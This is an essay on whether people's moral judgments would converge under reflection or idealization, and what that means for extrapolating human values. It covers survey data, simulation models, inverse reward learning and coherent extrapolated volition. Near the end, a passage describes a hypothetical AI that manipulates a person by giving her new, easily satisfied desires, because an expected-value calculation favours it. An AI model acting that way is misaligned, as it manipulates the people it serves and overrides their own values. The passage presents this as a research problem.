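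The three strongest preferences were for humans over animals, for more lives over fewer, and for the young over the old. Players spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones, so they chose the young in about three out of four such dilemmas. Nearly half a million players also reported their age, education, gender, income, politics and religious views. None of these characteristics reversed a preference. For example, men and women both favoured sparing women, though women did so more strongly. But these are averages for large groups, and players still spared the old in about a quarter of the choices between young and old.

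Awad and colleagues then sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 players each into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one combines Latin America with France and some former French territories. Players in the Eastern cluster favoured the young much less than others did. Players in the Southern cluster favoured the young more, and they had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women and for physically fit people. Only the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and the moderate preference for people crossing legally were about equally strong everywhere.

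The clusters differ mainly in how much weight they give to the same considerations, so they can still agree about many cases. Suppose Anna thinks saving one child is worth as much as saving 1.4 old people, and Ben thinks it is worth as much as saving 2.8. If they must choose between saving a group of children and a group of old people, and each group has one to five people, there are 25 possible choices. Ben gives each child twice as much weight as Anna does, but they disagree about only five of these choices (20%). Similarly, in the trolley survey, acceptance rates for the scenarios differed between countries but fell in the same order everywhere.

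Some of the differences between countries correlate with their economies and institutions. Players from countries with greater economic inequality treated rich and poor characters less equally, and players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues suggest two explanations for the link with inequality. People who see inequality every day may come to accept it, or a country's egalitarian norms may shape both its economy and its people's answers. Someone who learned that the first explanation was true of her might discount her judgment as distorted by her surroundings, which would bring her closer to people elsewhere. If the second were true, she would not have that reason to discount her judgment, because it would express a value she holds.

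The players were volunteers with internet access and an interest in driverless cars. Such people may be more alike across countries than the general public is, so the survey could understate how much whole populations differ.

### Why the number of clusters depends on the method

Awad and colleagues chose how many clusters to divide countries into, so their three clusters do not show that humanity has three moralities. Their method, hierarchical clustering, starts with each of the 130 countries in its own cluster. At each step it merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation inside clusters, until only one cluster remains. The result is a tree that can be cut to give any number of clusters from 130 to one. A cut nearer the single countries would separate Latin America from the rest of the Southern cluster, and the English-speaking countries from the Scandinavian ones.

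The researchers also standardized each preference, measuring how far each country was from the average in units of the typical spread between countries. This can make countries that share a preference look like opposites. If the average preference for the young is 49 points and the typical spread is 10, a country at 39 points scores −1 and a country at 59 scores +1. Yet players in the first country spare the young in about 70% of dilemmas, and players in the second in about 80%. Standardizing also gives every factor the same influence on the clusters, including factors on which countries hardly differ.

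The clusters match older maps of cultural similarity fairly well, and the same three appeared when the researchers looked only at players who relied on the pictures without opening the written descriptions, so they aren't arbitrary. But they group national averages, so they don't show how many groups of like-minded individuals there are. A country where everyone slightly favours the young can have the same average as one where most people strongly favour the young and a minority strongly favours the old.

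### The dispute over convergence

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether reflective equilibrium would bring people with different moral views to agree. Peter Singer in 1974 and Richard Brandt in 1979 both thought it would not. According to Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, they considered the method too conservative, because people keep so much of what they start with that their initial disagreements survive. Brandt added that the method offers no way to settle a disagreement between two people who have both followed it. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he also complains that nobody has given a reason to think that how firmly a person believes something corresponds to how credible it is. If he is right, two people can each make their convictions fully coherent, and neither has a reason to prefer their own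 result to the other's.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made the objection more exact in 2010. They granted, for the sake of argument, that each person has only one equilibrium. Even then, people who reason flawlessly from different starting points may end up far apart. They thought this a serious fault because a good method of inquiry should lead people who follow it perfectly towards the same view. One of their examples is a person whose considered judgments include the claim that killing at random is morally required. Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment concern the state of the person judging, and she may be calm, well informed and disinterested, so the conditions do not exclude her belief.

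They suggested letting people start only from judgments they are justified in holding. This would exclude the random killer, but someone would have to decide which judgments are justified before reflection begins. Most defenders of reflective equilibrium reject the restriction because they think people find out which of their judgments are justified by reflecting, with every relevant theory under consideration. They can also compare the random killer with a scientist so committed to creationism that careful laboratory work never changes her mind. Few people would blame experimental method for her conclusions. The comparison is a fair defense of reflection as a source of justification, but defenders who make it concede that reflection would not bring the killer to the same view as everyone else.

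Norman Daniels hoped that the background theories in wide reflective equilibrium would make moral disagreement more tractable. When two people disagree about a principle, each has to explain what else supports their view, and the dispute may turn out to be about something easier to argue over. Oona, the imaginary inquirer, could disagree with someone about how to distribute wealth only because he was surer than she was that nobody is responsible for anything. Once they see this, they can argue about free will instead of repeating their judgments about the poor.

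This is progress only if the background theory rests on something other than the disputed verdicts, so Daniels required that it draw at least partly on separate judgments. The encyclopedia gives an example of the circular reasoning this excludes. Someone believes that nobody should be very badly off, infers from this that nobody is responsible for their choices, and then cites the lack of responsibility as support for her original belief. But the requirement can't ensure that two people have the same separate judgments about free will, and if they don't, they will disagree about free will instead and be no closer to agreement.

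The charge of conservatism is easier to answer. Rawls called even our firmest convictions provisional, and Michael DePaul has argued that a person may abandon most of what she first believed, as someone won over by Marx or Nietzsche might. But people who can change their views that much can also come to disagree more. Two friends with nearly identical opinions might read the same books and be converted to different views. DePaul thought that wide reflective equilibrium might produce more agreement than people began with but would probably end in "a small number of alternative moral views with significant differences".

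Freivogel thinks his simulations support DePaul's prediction, since agreement rose without becoming complete. They support the first half of the prediction better than the second. The typical pool of only seven sentences had 22 end states across all starting points. That is a small share of the possible positions, but more than most people would call a small number of moral views.

How much convergence matters depends on what it is supposed to establish. The philosopher Michael Smith seems to hold that there are moral truths only if rational inquirers would converge on a common view. On that account, a few stable but incompatible end states would count against there being moral truths. T. M. Scanlon is less troubled by them. He advises someone who discovers that another person has reached a different equilibrium to trace where their reasoning diverged and ask who made the better decision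 at each point. If she finds no fault in either person's decisions, she can judge that both views are equally justified, which Scanlon calls pluralism rather than relativism. Anyone who hoped to extend human judgments into one value system would still have to choose between the two views.

### Ten agents who reflect alone

Kelly and McGrath traced the lack of convergence to different starting points. Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that people may diverge even when they start from the same point, because the method leaves them choices. The agents in their model, unlike those in the model with pools of sentences, consider cases one at a time, as philosophers do when somebody thinks of a new thought experiment.

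The model represents each case as a string of yes-or-no answers about its features. For example, four questions could describe a rescue. Does it save more people than it kills? Does the threat already exist? Does the rescue work without using the victim as a means? Does it avoid physical force against the victim? With the answers in that order, the switch case is YYYY, the loop YYNY, the hospital gas case YNYY and the footbridge YYNN.

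A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the share of features on which another case may differ from the central case and still fall under the rule. If the central case is YYYY and the tolerance is 0.25, another case may differ on one of the four features. This rule permits the switch, the loop and the gas, and forbids the push.

Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them, and others come with none. The agent takes the next case and checks it against her rule. If she has no intuition about it, or her intuition agrees with the rule, she follows the rule. If the two conflict, she has four options:

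- drop the intuition and follow the rule;
- put the case aside, and drop the intuition if it comes up again;
- change the tolerance just enough to fit the intuition;
- change the central case, by altering as few features as possible.

She can never undo a verdict she has already given. She is in equilibrium once she has classified every case and her rule matches all her verdicts.

Suppose Ben starts with the rule above and has judged only the switch case. He then considers the footbridge case and feels that the push is permissible. If he drops this intuition, his rule stays the same. If he raises the tolerance to 0.5, the rule permits all four cases. If he changes the centre instead, he can change either its third or its fourth feature, and the method doesn't specify which.

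| Case | Original rule | Tolerance raised to 0.5 | Centre moved to YYNY | Centre moved to YYYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch (YYYY) | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Loop (YYNY) | permitted | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Gas (YNYY) | permitted | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Footbridge (YYNN) | forbidden | permitted | permitted | permitted |

One intuition about one case can therefore lead to four different rules. The two rules with a new centre disagree about 6 of the 16 possible cases. The order in which Ben judges the cases also matters. If he had judged the loop before the footbridge, his original rule would have permitted the loop, and he could not then have moved the centre to YYYN without reversing that verdict.

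Baumgaertner and Lassiter also work out how many equilibria there are. With *n* features there are 2^*n* possible central cases. Each can have *n* − 1 tolerances, if we leave out the ones that make the rule trivial, so the number of non-trivial equilibria is

(*n* − 1) · 2^*n*.

For *n* = 5 this is 4 × 32 = 128. Five features also allow 32 different cases, which someone could sort into permitted and forbidden in about 4.3 billion ways. Requiring a rule of this simple form eliminates nearly all of them before intuitions play any part. If the 128 that remain were equally likely, two agents would agree by chance less than 1% of the time.

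### What the agents had to share

The researchers simulated communities of ten agents and counted how many different equilibria each community reached. When the agents started with different rules, each community reached close to ten on average. That is hardly better than chance, since ten agents each choosing at random from 128 equilibria would pick about 9.7 different ones.

Agents who all started with the same rule did better, but in every version of the simulation they drifted apart as they reflected, and they drifted further when more cases came with intuitions. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, an agent has to make a choice, and agents who choose differently have different rules when they meet the next case. Agents who preferred to adjust their tolerance stayed closer together than those who preferred to move the central case, because there are only a few tolerances to choose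 from, but some of them became so strict that they accepted no cases.

The number of equilibria stayed low when the agents in the model shared five things: the starting rule, the preferred way of handling conflicts, a ranking of which features matter most, the proportion of cases that came with intuitions, and the order in which they met the cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter point out that it would be astonishing if real people had all of this in common. Agents who also shared the same intuitions could still end up disagreeing, because an agent that usually handles conflicts in one way occasionally uses another, and a few such departures were enough to separate agents that had begun identically.

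When statisticians fit models to people's choices, more answers usually bring well-fitting models closer together, so the effect of intuitions is surprising. It probably arises because the simulated intuitions were mostly random. Real answers about kidney patients reflect something stable in the person who gives them, so each new answer helps to identify it, whereas a random intuition pulls the rule in a direction that the next one may reverse. The researchers also tested a more orderly arrangement, in which an agent could have an intuition in favour of a case only if the case had a certain feature. This helped agents to agree when few cases came with intuitions, but made no noticeable difference once more than about a tenth of them did. That is some evidence that randomness isn't the whole explanation, although one necessary feature is still much less structure than most people's moral judgments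 have.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter say that they simplified the model in ways that favour the method, so real people should find agreement harder. The simplifications do make it easier to reach an equilibrium, which the model guarantees, but it is doubtful that they make agreement between people easier. The ban on undoing earlier verdicts ensures that each agent finishes, but it also locks in the effects of the order in which she happened to meet the cases. Someone who could revise her verdicts might notice that an early one was all that kept her from a better rule, and other people might reach the same rule by correcting different mistakes.

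Treating cases as strings of features also creates disagreements that no moral theory would. In the table, the last rule permits pushing the man but forbids turning the trolley in the loop, although turning the trolley is less objectionable on every feature where the two cases differ. This happens because the model measures only how similar cases are, not which features count in an act's favour. Requiring that removing an objection can never make an act worse would exclude rules like this one.

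Finally, the number of equilibria is a poor measure of how much people disagree. With five features, two rules that each permit all but one case can differ on at most 2 of the 32 cases. Two rules with opposite central cases and a tolerance of 0.4 differ on all 32. A community that reaches ten equilibria could therefore have only minor disagreements, or it could include people who disagree about every case.

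### Agreement on politics alone

People may not need the same value system to live under the same institutions. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls accepted that free societies will always contain incompatible moral outlooks, which he called comprehensive doctrines. He hoped that their followers could still agree on one conception of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own doctrine. He did not try to show that citizens were likely to reach what he called full reflective equilibrium, in which every citizen has considered the alternatives and all accept the same conception in equilibrium.

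Lohse (2024), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, used the model with pools of sentences to study when citizens come to accept a political conception. His pool of 17 sentences contained four comprehensive doctrines, twelve everyday moral judgments and one political conception. He randomly set each doctrine to imply each everyday judgment, contradict it or do neither. The simulated citizens started with opinions about the everyday judgments only. Lohse had them revise one sentence at a time because nobody could compare the billions of positions that even a modest pool allows. He varied how the doctrines were related to the political conception, ran the process 70,000 times and recorded how often a citizen ended up accepting the conception.

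Across all runs, 34.7% did. The table shows how the average changed with the number of doctrines that had a given relation to the conception.

| Relation to the political conception | Acceptance if no doctrine has it | Acceptance if all four have it |
|---|---|---|
| The doctrine implies it | 33.5% | 74.5% |
| The doctrine is neutral about it | 39.4% | 0% |
| The doctrine contradicts it | about 40% | 0% |

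The figures in the middle column are as high as they are partly because Lohse included two further logical relations for which he could not think of a realistic example. One of them, in which rejecting a doctrine commits a person to the conception, raised acceptance to 100% when all four doctrines had it. Acceptance was lower in societies with a mixture of realistic relations. When two doctrines implied the conception and two were neutral, 32.7% of citizens accepted it. When two implied it and two contradicted it, 37.6% did.

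Rawls seems to have assumed that a doctrine must support the political conception, not merely tolerate it. Lohse takes his results to agree with this, but calls them a benchmark rather than a final answer. We can learn very little from the zero for neutrality, however, because the design made it unavoidable. Citizens had no opinions about political questions at the start, so only a link to one of the doctrines could lead them to the conception. Real citizens have views about elections and free speech that don't come from their religion or moral philosophy, and may accept a conception of justice because it fits those views. Lohse proposes adding such judgments to the pool as the next step.

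The 74.5% figure is more informative, because every doctrine in those societies implies the conception and about a quarter of the citizens still don't accept it. This is probably because many of them never adopt a doctrine. In 37% of all runs, the person's final theory consisted only of everyday judgments, which have no connection to the conception.

Whether 74.5% is enough depends on how many people have to agree. If ten citizens each accepted the conception with that probability, independently of the others, all ten would accept it only about 5% of the time, but at least six would about 92% of the time. Lohse's definition of full equilibrium allows either standard, since it refers to "all (or most)" citizens. He also warns that some structures may raise acceptance by making people's doctrines more alike, which would not show that agreement can survive deep differences.

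### Comparing conclusions

Real people, unlike the simulated ones, find out what others have concluded. Freivogel follows Scanlon and Tersman in thinking that someone who learns that careful people have reached a very different equilibrium has a new reason to re-examine her own. An equilibrium that was stable while she reflected alone may therefore not stay stable.

Thinking longer alone is unlikely to have the same effect. Philosophers who were told to reflect were still as sensitive to the order of the cases as anyone else. In the experiments on population ethics, reflection shifted the average answers, but averages don't show whether individuals' answers moved closer together.

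Some researchers have made conversation part of the method. In a study of social disadvantage described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit discussed their theory with disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, then revised it in response. But members of the public may have no general theories to contribute, or may hold conflicting ones. The philosopher Alice Baderin therefore proposes using the public's judgments about particular cases and leaving the theorizing to philosophers. In her version the philosopher can still overrule the public, so two philosophers who consulted the same people could reach different conclusions.

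Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who told each other their rules and verdicts would agree sooner and more reliably, and that influential members would reduce the number of equilibria further. They compare this to legal precedent, where judges must fit their decisions to earlier ones, and to a teacher who tells students which answer to a thought experiment most philosophers accept. Both practices lead people to make the same choices where the method allows more than one.

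This kind of agreement depends on which case a community settles first. If Ben's community had settled the loop case before considering the footbridge case, later members would inherit that verdict and base their rules on it. Another community with the same intuitions might start with the footbridge case and forbid turning the trolley in the loop case. Each community could reach complete agreement among its own members, and a visitor who saw only one of them couldn't tell that the same judgments also allowed other views.

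## How the choice of idealization changes the result

Reflection and conversation can correct Anna's mistakes, but they can also give her different values. Someone who extrapolates her judgments wants to keep only the corrections. Philosophers try to do this with an idealization. They specify an improvement to the judge, such as full information or more time, and treat the judgments she would then make as authoritative. But to call a change an improvement, we have to know which parts of Anna's thinking are values and which are errors.

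Sometimes it is easy to tell whether we are correcting a person's mistake or changing their values. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is inside. Giving him box B, which contains the diamond, serves him better, and nobody would say that his values had changed. Anna's refusal to push the man off the footbridge is harder to classify. She may care only about the number of lives saved, with the thought of shoving someone clouding her judgment, in which case she would approve of the push once we corrected her error. Or she may think it wrong to use force on a person, in which case there is no error to correct. Evidence that an emotional reaction causes her refusal would not decide between the two readings, since emotions are one way people notice what they value.

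### Why behaviour does not separate values from errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this difficulty is general. The paper is about computer programs that infer what people want from what they do, but its argument applies equally to moral judgments.

They divide a person into two parts. The reward function *R* represents her values, and gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner *p* turns those values into a policy *π*, which is a complete list of what she does in every situation:

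*π* = *p*(*R*).

The planner contains all her biases and all her skill at pursuing her values. An observer who knows *π* has to infer *p* and *R* from it.

The first result is that every reward function fits Anna's behaviour, because we can pair any reward function with a planner that ignores it and always returns *π*. One extra question could separate the capped and uncapped functions in the war dilemma, but more questions do not help here because the observer already knows what Anna would do in every situation.

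The table shows four pairs of planner and values that fit her trolley verdicts. In the first two rows, the alternative to each act has the opposite score. The last column shows what happens if we keep the values and replace the planner with one that always picks the highest-scoring act.

| Reading of Anna | Her values | How she reaches verdicts | Verdicts after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | turning +1, pushing −1 | picks the higher score | turn, don't push |
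| Inverted | turning −1, pushing +1 | picks the lower score | don't turn, push |
| Indifferent | everything 0 | gives the same verdicts whatever her values | none |
| Obedient | +1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | picks the higher score | all her present verdicts, including any mistakes |

"Pushing is wrong" can therefore come from a reliable judge who objects to pushing or from a systematically inverted one who favours it. Suppose someone has to act for Anna on the footbridge and can't rule out either reading. Whichever option they choose, they may get −1 when +1 was available, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1 on both readings, and no policy can guarantee a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, which says that for any policy someone follows on Anna's behalf, there are possible values by which it loses at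 least half as much as the worst policy could.

### Why simplicity does not pick the intended reading

Choosing the simplest pair that fits does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Their argument has four steps:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits Anna's behaviour. Applying its planner to its reward function gives her policy, and the instruction to do so is short.
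2. Another short instruction turns the policy into the indifferent or the obedient reading.
3. Those two readings are therefore longer than the simplest pair by at most a small constant, *c*.
4. Reversing the sign of both the values and the planner also takes only a short instruction, so the inverted reading is at most *c* longer than the reliable one.

The size of *c* depends on the programming language. It could be huge in a contrived language, but in ordinary ones "pick the lowest" is about as short as "pick the highest". The proof allows the reliable and inverted readings to differ slightly in length, so a strict preference for the shorter program might still favour one by a few bits. But a difference that small would be a poor reason to conclude that Anna doesn't want the man pushed.

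The paper also argues that the pair most people would consider right is much more complex than the indifferent and obedient ones, because it must include which of a person's habits are errors and how large each error is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to include such details. The obedient reading doesn't have to include them, because on that reading nobody makes mistakes.

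Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last claim only as a conjecture. Critics reply that human behaviour may come from complicated values and a fallible planner, in which case that pair could also be the shortest description of it. They add that the argument would apply equally to physics. A physicist could describe the universe with an empty starting state and a single law that lists everything that ever happens, but simplicity still seems to help physicists find better laws.

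If the critics are right, the indifferent and obedient readings are ruled out by a small margin, but the inverted one is not. The comparison with physics also leaves out what the values are for. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* says that, in this context, we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences, not to predict what people will do. The reliable and inverted readings make the same predictions about Anna but imply opposite advice about how to help her.

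### How few extra assumptions might be enough

People interpret each other's values all the time, and their interpretations often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", or assumptions about likely values or reasonable thinking that nobody can derive from behaviour alone.

One such assumption can go a long way. Suppose Anna is noisily rational, meaning that she makes random mistakes but is more likely to choose an option the more she values it:

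log[P(*a*)/P(*b*)] = [*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)]/*T*.

*T* measures how noisy her choices are. If she turns the trolley 90% of the time, the left side is log 9, or about 2.2, so turning is worth 2.2*T* more to her than not turning. If we assumed that she tends to choose what she values less, the same answers would give −2.2*T*. The Bradley-Terry model of the kidney choices has this form, so anyone who treats its weights as a person's values is assuming that the person chooses what she values more, more often than not.

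Later researchers asked how much remains uncertain about an agent's values once the type of planner is known. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that many reward functions can fit the sequential decisions of a noisily rational agent in one environment, but that observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine its reward function up to a constant. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain possible given various kinds of data, and when the differences between them matter in practice. These results depend on the assumption about the planner. If Anna makes the same mistake every time, a method that expects only random errors will treat the mistake as something she values.

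Observing the judge's internal reasoning may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a hand that only four tens can beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls. She may be trying to win his money, because the odds favour her, or to flatter him by letting him win, because his confidence suggests he has the better hand. We could tell which if we could see that her reasoning used only the cards or only Bob's behaviour. But we would have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that again requires interpretation.

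Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic possibility in which a program can learn what a preference is from a few labelled examples of biases. It can then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels, which it could not have interpreted before. In his pessimistic possibility, preferences and biases are too entangled for this, and the program classifies the labelled examples correctly but misclassifies cases unlike them. He thinks the tendency to be swayed by irrelevant numbers is formally very close to a preference for one taste over another, and he notes that moral concern about purity reuses part of the emotion of disgust.

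In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people are more impatient in their choices than in their stated preferences. Such a difference may reveal a bias, but it doesn't show whether the bias is in the choices or in the stated preferences. Someone who praises generosity but rarely gives may be weak-willed, or may only want to sound generous.

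### What each idealization changes in the judge

Philosophers proposed idealized judges long before anyone stated the problem in terms of planners. Reflective equilibrium is one idealization, and the other main proposals change different things about the judge.

Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) defines an act as right if any ideal observer would approve of it. An ideal observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no personal interests or attachments at stake, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Because "otherwise normal" people can differ, two observers could meet these conditions and still react differently, in which case the theory gives no verdict.

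In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a particular person's desire rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, she repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, without anyone praising, blaming or rewarding her. Brandt wanted a test that did not rely on value judgments, so a cruel desire counts as rational if vivid knowledge of its effects doesn't weaken it.

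Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) turns the idealized person into an adviser. A fully rational version of Anna has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has made her desires as coherent and unified as she can. Anna has reason to do what this adviser would want her to do in her actual situation, given her actual flaws. In an example Smith adapts, a man has just lost a game of squash and is furious. His fully rational self would walk over and shake the winner's hand. But if he would probably hit the winner with his racket when he got there, his adviser would want him to leave. Smith holds that such reasons exist only if all fully rational advisers would agree.

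Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Fred's extrapolated volition would then not include killing Steve.

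| Idealization | What changes in the judge | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Firth's ideal observer | gains all non-moral facts, loses personal interests and attachments | the rest of her psychology |
| Brandt's psychotherapy | faces the facts vividly and repeatedly | the desires she started with |
| Smith's adviser | has no false beliefs, and makes her desires coherent | how she makes them coherent, unless all advisers converge |
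| Yudkowsky's volition | knows more, thinks faster, fulfils her own wishes about what kind of person to be | the starting definition of volition |

Yudkowsky allows that extrapolating what a person would want could give more than one result, and he proposes three measures of what could go wrong. Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one but complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. He would readily agree with a result at short distance, need extended education and argument before agreeing with one at medium distance, and find one at long distance incomprehensible.

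Disagreement between people matters too. A strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. In his original plan, spread, muddle and distance would count more against steering people towards an outcome than against preventing one. He soon reconsidered whether such rules belonged in the AI's starting instructions. But if people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

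Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, also limits the AI to acting on what most extrapolated people would predictably want. For example, nearly everyone might want to avoid being turned into paperclips, even if they agreed about little else. This limit makes the proposal safer, but it does not settle the questions on which extrapolated people differ.

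The result can also depend on whether we extrapolate people's values before or after combining them. A commenter in the online discussion *CEV* argues that people become harder to reconcile the further we extrapolate them, and suggests combining their wishes first. Suppose Anna accepts two claims, that future people count as much as living ones and that we must make sacrifices for anyone who counts equally. Ben accepts only the first and Carla only the second, so only Anna concludes that we must make sacrifices for future people. If we work out each person's conclusion and then vote, this duty loses by two to one. If we vote on the claims first, each passes by two to one, and the duty follows from them.

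### One person, two idealizations

Two reasonable idealizations can also disagree about a single person. Suppose Anna can donate money to help either ten people in the town where she grew up or fifty strangers abroad, by the same amount each. She gives each person in the town eight times the weight of a stranger, so she scores the first option at 80 and the second at 50, and donates to the town.

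In one idealization, which follows Brandt, Anna repeatedly pictures the strangers' lives in as much detail as she knows her neighbours' lives. Much of her extra concern for her neighbours came from knowing their faces, so the weight falls from eight to two. The town now scores 20, and she gives the money to the strangers.

The other idealization makes Anna more like the person she wishes she were. She learns exactly what the donation would do in each place, then examines her motives. She finds she partly wants her neighbours to admire her. She is ashamed of that and drops it, which lowers the weight to six. The rest of her motive is loyalty to people who helped raise her, and she is proud of it. The town scores 60, and she still gives the money there.

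Both versions of Anna have all the relevant facts, and neither contradicts herself. They disagree whenever a donation could help between two and six times as many strangers as neighbours. The first says the second is loyal to her neighbours only because she has not really looked at the strangers' lives. The second answers that the exercise weakened the first's attachment to her neighbours, and that a similar exercise might weaken a mother's attachment to her child.

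Combining the two procedures doesn't settle the weight, because the result depends on which comes first. If Anna does the vivid exercise first, she is no longer proud of her loyalty when she examines her motives, and the weight stays at two. If she examines her motives first, she may refuse the exercise because she knows what it would do to her, and the weight stays at six. Anna now would like to be both fully informed and loyal, and she has never had to choose between them.

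### Objections to full information

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubts that anyone could be as fully informed as these theories require. To compare two lives, a person may have to know what each is like from the inside, not just read about it. But living one life can make it impossible to experience another as the person living it does. Someone who had sampled many ways of life could not know what it is like to be an Amish person who is unaware of the alternatives. Erasing her memory between lives would solve that problem, but she would still have to recall and compare them all at the end, and it is unclear why her reaction to such a strange experience should be authoritative.

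Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raises a related problem. Somebody able to appreciate every possible life might need abilities and traits so different from Anna's that she could reasonably ask why this person's preferences should determine what is good for her. Dale Dorsey has argued that both critics and defenders of such theories overlook that idealization can play very different roles. Telling Fred where the diamond is helps him get what he already wants, whereas the vivid exercise changes what Anna wants. The reason for trusting the first kind of idealization therefore doesn't automatically apply to the second.

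The more an idealization improves a person, the greater the worry. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, suggests that many people would see their idealized selves as undesirably alien, and cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for a fuller discussion. A version of Anna who knew every fact would need a mind far larger than a human brain. If this version recommended replacing everything Anna loves with something Anna could not understand, Anna could not tell whether her idealized self had discovered something valuable or made a mistake.

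A deeper problem is how to choose the idealization. Full information is an attractive standard because it doesn't seem to depend on anyone's values, but the two Annas show that it doesn't determine how to treat loyalty. We could base the choice on Anna's present attitudes, but these may conflict, and this approach implies that she can never be wrong about which idealization to use. We could instead ask what she would choose after idealization, but we would first have to pick a way to idealize her, and each of her idealized selves approves of the process that produced it.

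One reply is to idealize in small steps. Anna may not be able to specify a perfect judge, but she may be confident that she judges better when she has slept, knows the basic facts and isn't under threat. The improved Anna can then choose the next step, and so on. This is sensible and avoids handing authority all at once to a judge who is alien to her. But it doesn't guarantee a single result, because two reasonable first steps can lead to selves who prefer different second steps.

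Armstrong has argued that many of our values are underdefined, meaning that we have no answer until something prompts us to form one. Around 1950, 36% of Americans said that communist reporters should be free to report from the United States. When the survey first asked whether American reporters should be free to report from the Soviet Union, 73% said so. Some people must have had no settled view, and the first question led them to think of either fairness or national security. If chance events settle such values, someone who controls those events can steer people's values.

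An AI whose job is to satisfy human values could have a reason to change those values. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that can either leave a person alone or give her new desires that are easy to satisfy. Suppose leaving her alone is worth 10, while changing her is worth 5 if her original values still count and 1,000 if the new desires count instead. Even if the AI gives only a 1% chance that the new desires count, changing her has an expected value of 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 14.95, so the AI changes her. Preventing this requires a rule about which influences are legitimate, but distinguishing persuasion from manipulation is one of the things we wanted an idealization for.

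### The case for convergence

The choice of idealization would matter little if all reasonable idealizations gave the same result. Smith thought there was some reason to expect that they would. He pointed out that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that people once disagreed about slavery as deeply as they now disagree about other questions. He attributed some persistent disagreements to people who accept what a religious authority tells them instead of thinking freely with others. His view implies that at least one of the two Annas has not finished thinking.

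Moral realists, who believe that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, can explain why agreement would grow as people think more carefully. People adding up a long column of figures make different mistakes, but they converge on the right total as they become more careful. If careful thinkers can detect moral truths, their errors should shrink in the same way. Some realists think experience lets us detect these truths. If pleasure is good and anyone who feels it can tell that it is, very different minds could learn this from feeling it. The argument requires that moral truths be detectable as well as exist, because a truth that nobody could detect would not bring people into agreement.

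A Forethought essay examines whether societies would converge in this way, assuming advanced AI will let people reflect far more than they can now. Its standard for convergence is demanding, because most people with power would have to reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it.

There is some evidence that idealization would make people's values converge. People with very different outlooks already want health, wealth and autonomy, and many of their moral disputes rest on factual disagreements that better information could settle. Attitudes to slavery, democracy and women's rights have moved in the same direction in much of the world. AI advisers might expose errors of reasoning that humans miss. As people become richer, they may run out of things to want for themselves and spend more on others.

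Forethought finds most of this weak. Health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so people can agree that they are good while disagreeing about what they are for. A life designed to maximize pleasure and one designed to satisfy the most preferences both start with good health, but may have little else in common. The past trend may reflect economic conditions or pressure to conform. In 1890, for example, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy after the US government pressed the church to end it. We also judge past progress by our present values, so history naturally seems to have moved towards them.

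People have also done little reflecting so far, and their values could move much further apart if they did more. Similarly, two people who start in the same spot and each walk 10 metres can't be more than 20 metres apart, but if they each walk 100 miles, they could end up 200 miles apart. A moral realist would reject this comparison because it assumes that nothing pulls people's values together as they reflect.

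Even if realism is true, people may not act on the truth. Forethought expects the correct view to strike most people as strange. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people to act on it, they may avoid learning claims that would require large sacrifices, and if it doesn't, they may accept the claims without changing how they act. This is less of a problem for extrapolation than for improving the future, since people who know what is right and don't do it have still converged on a value system.

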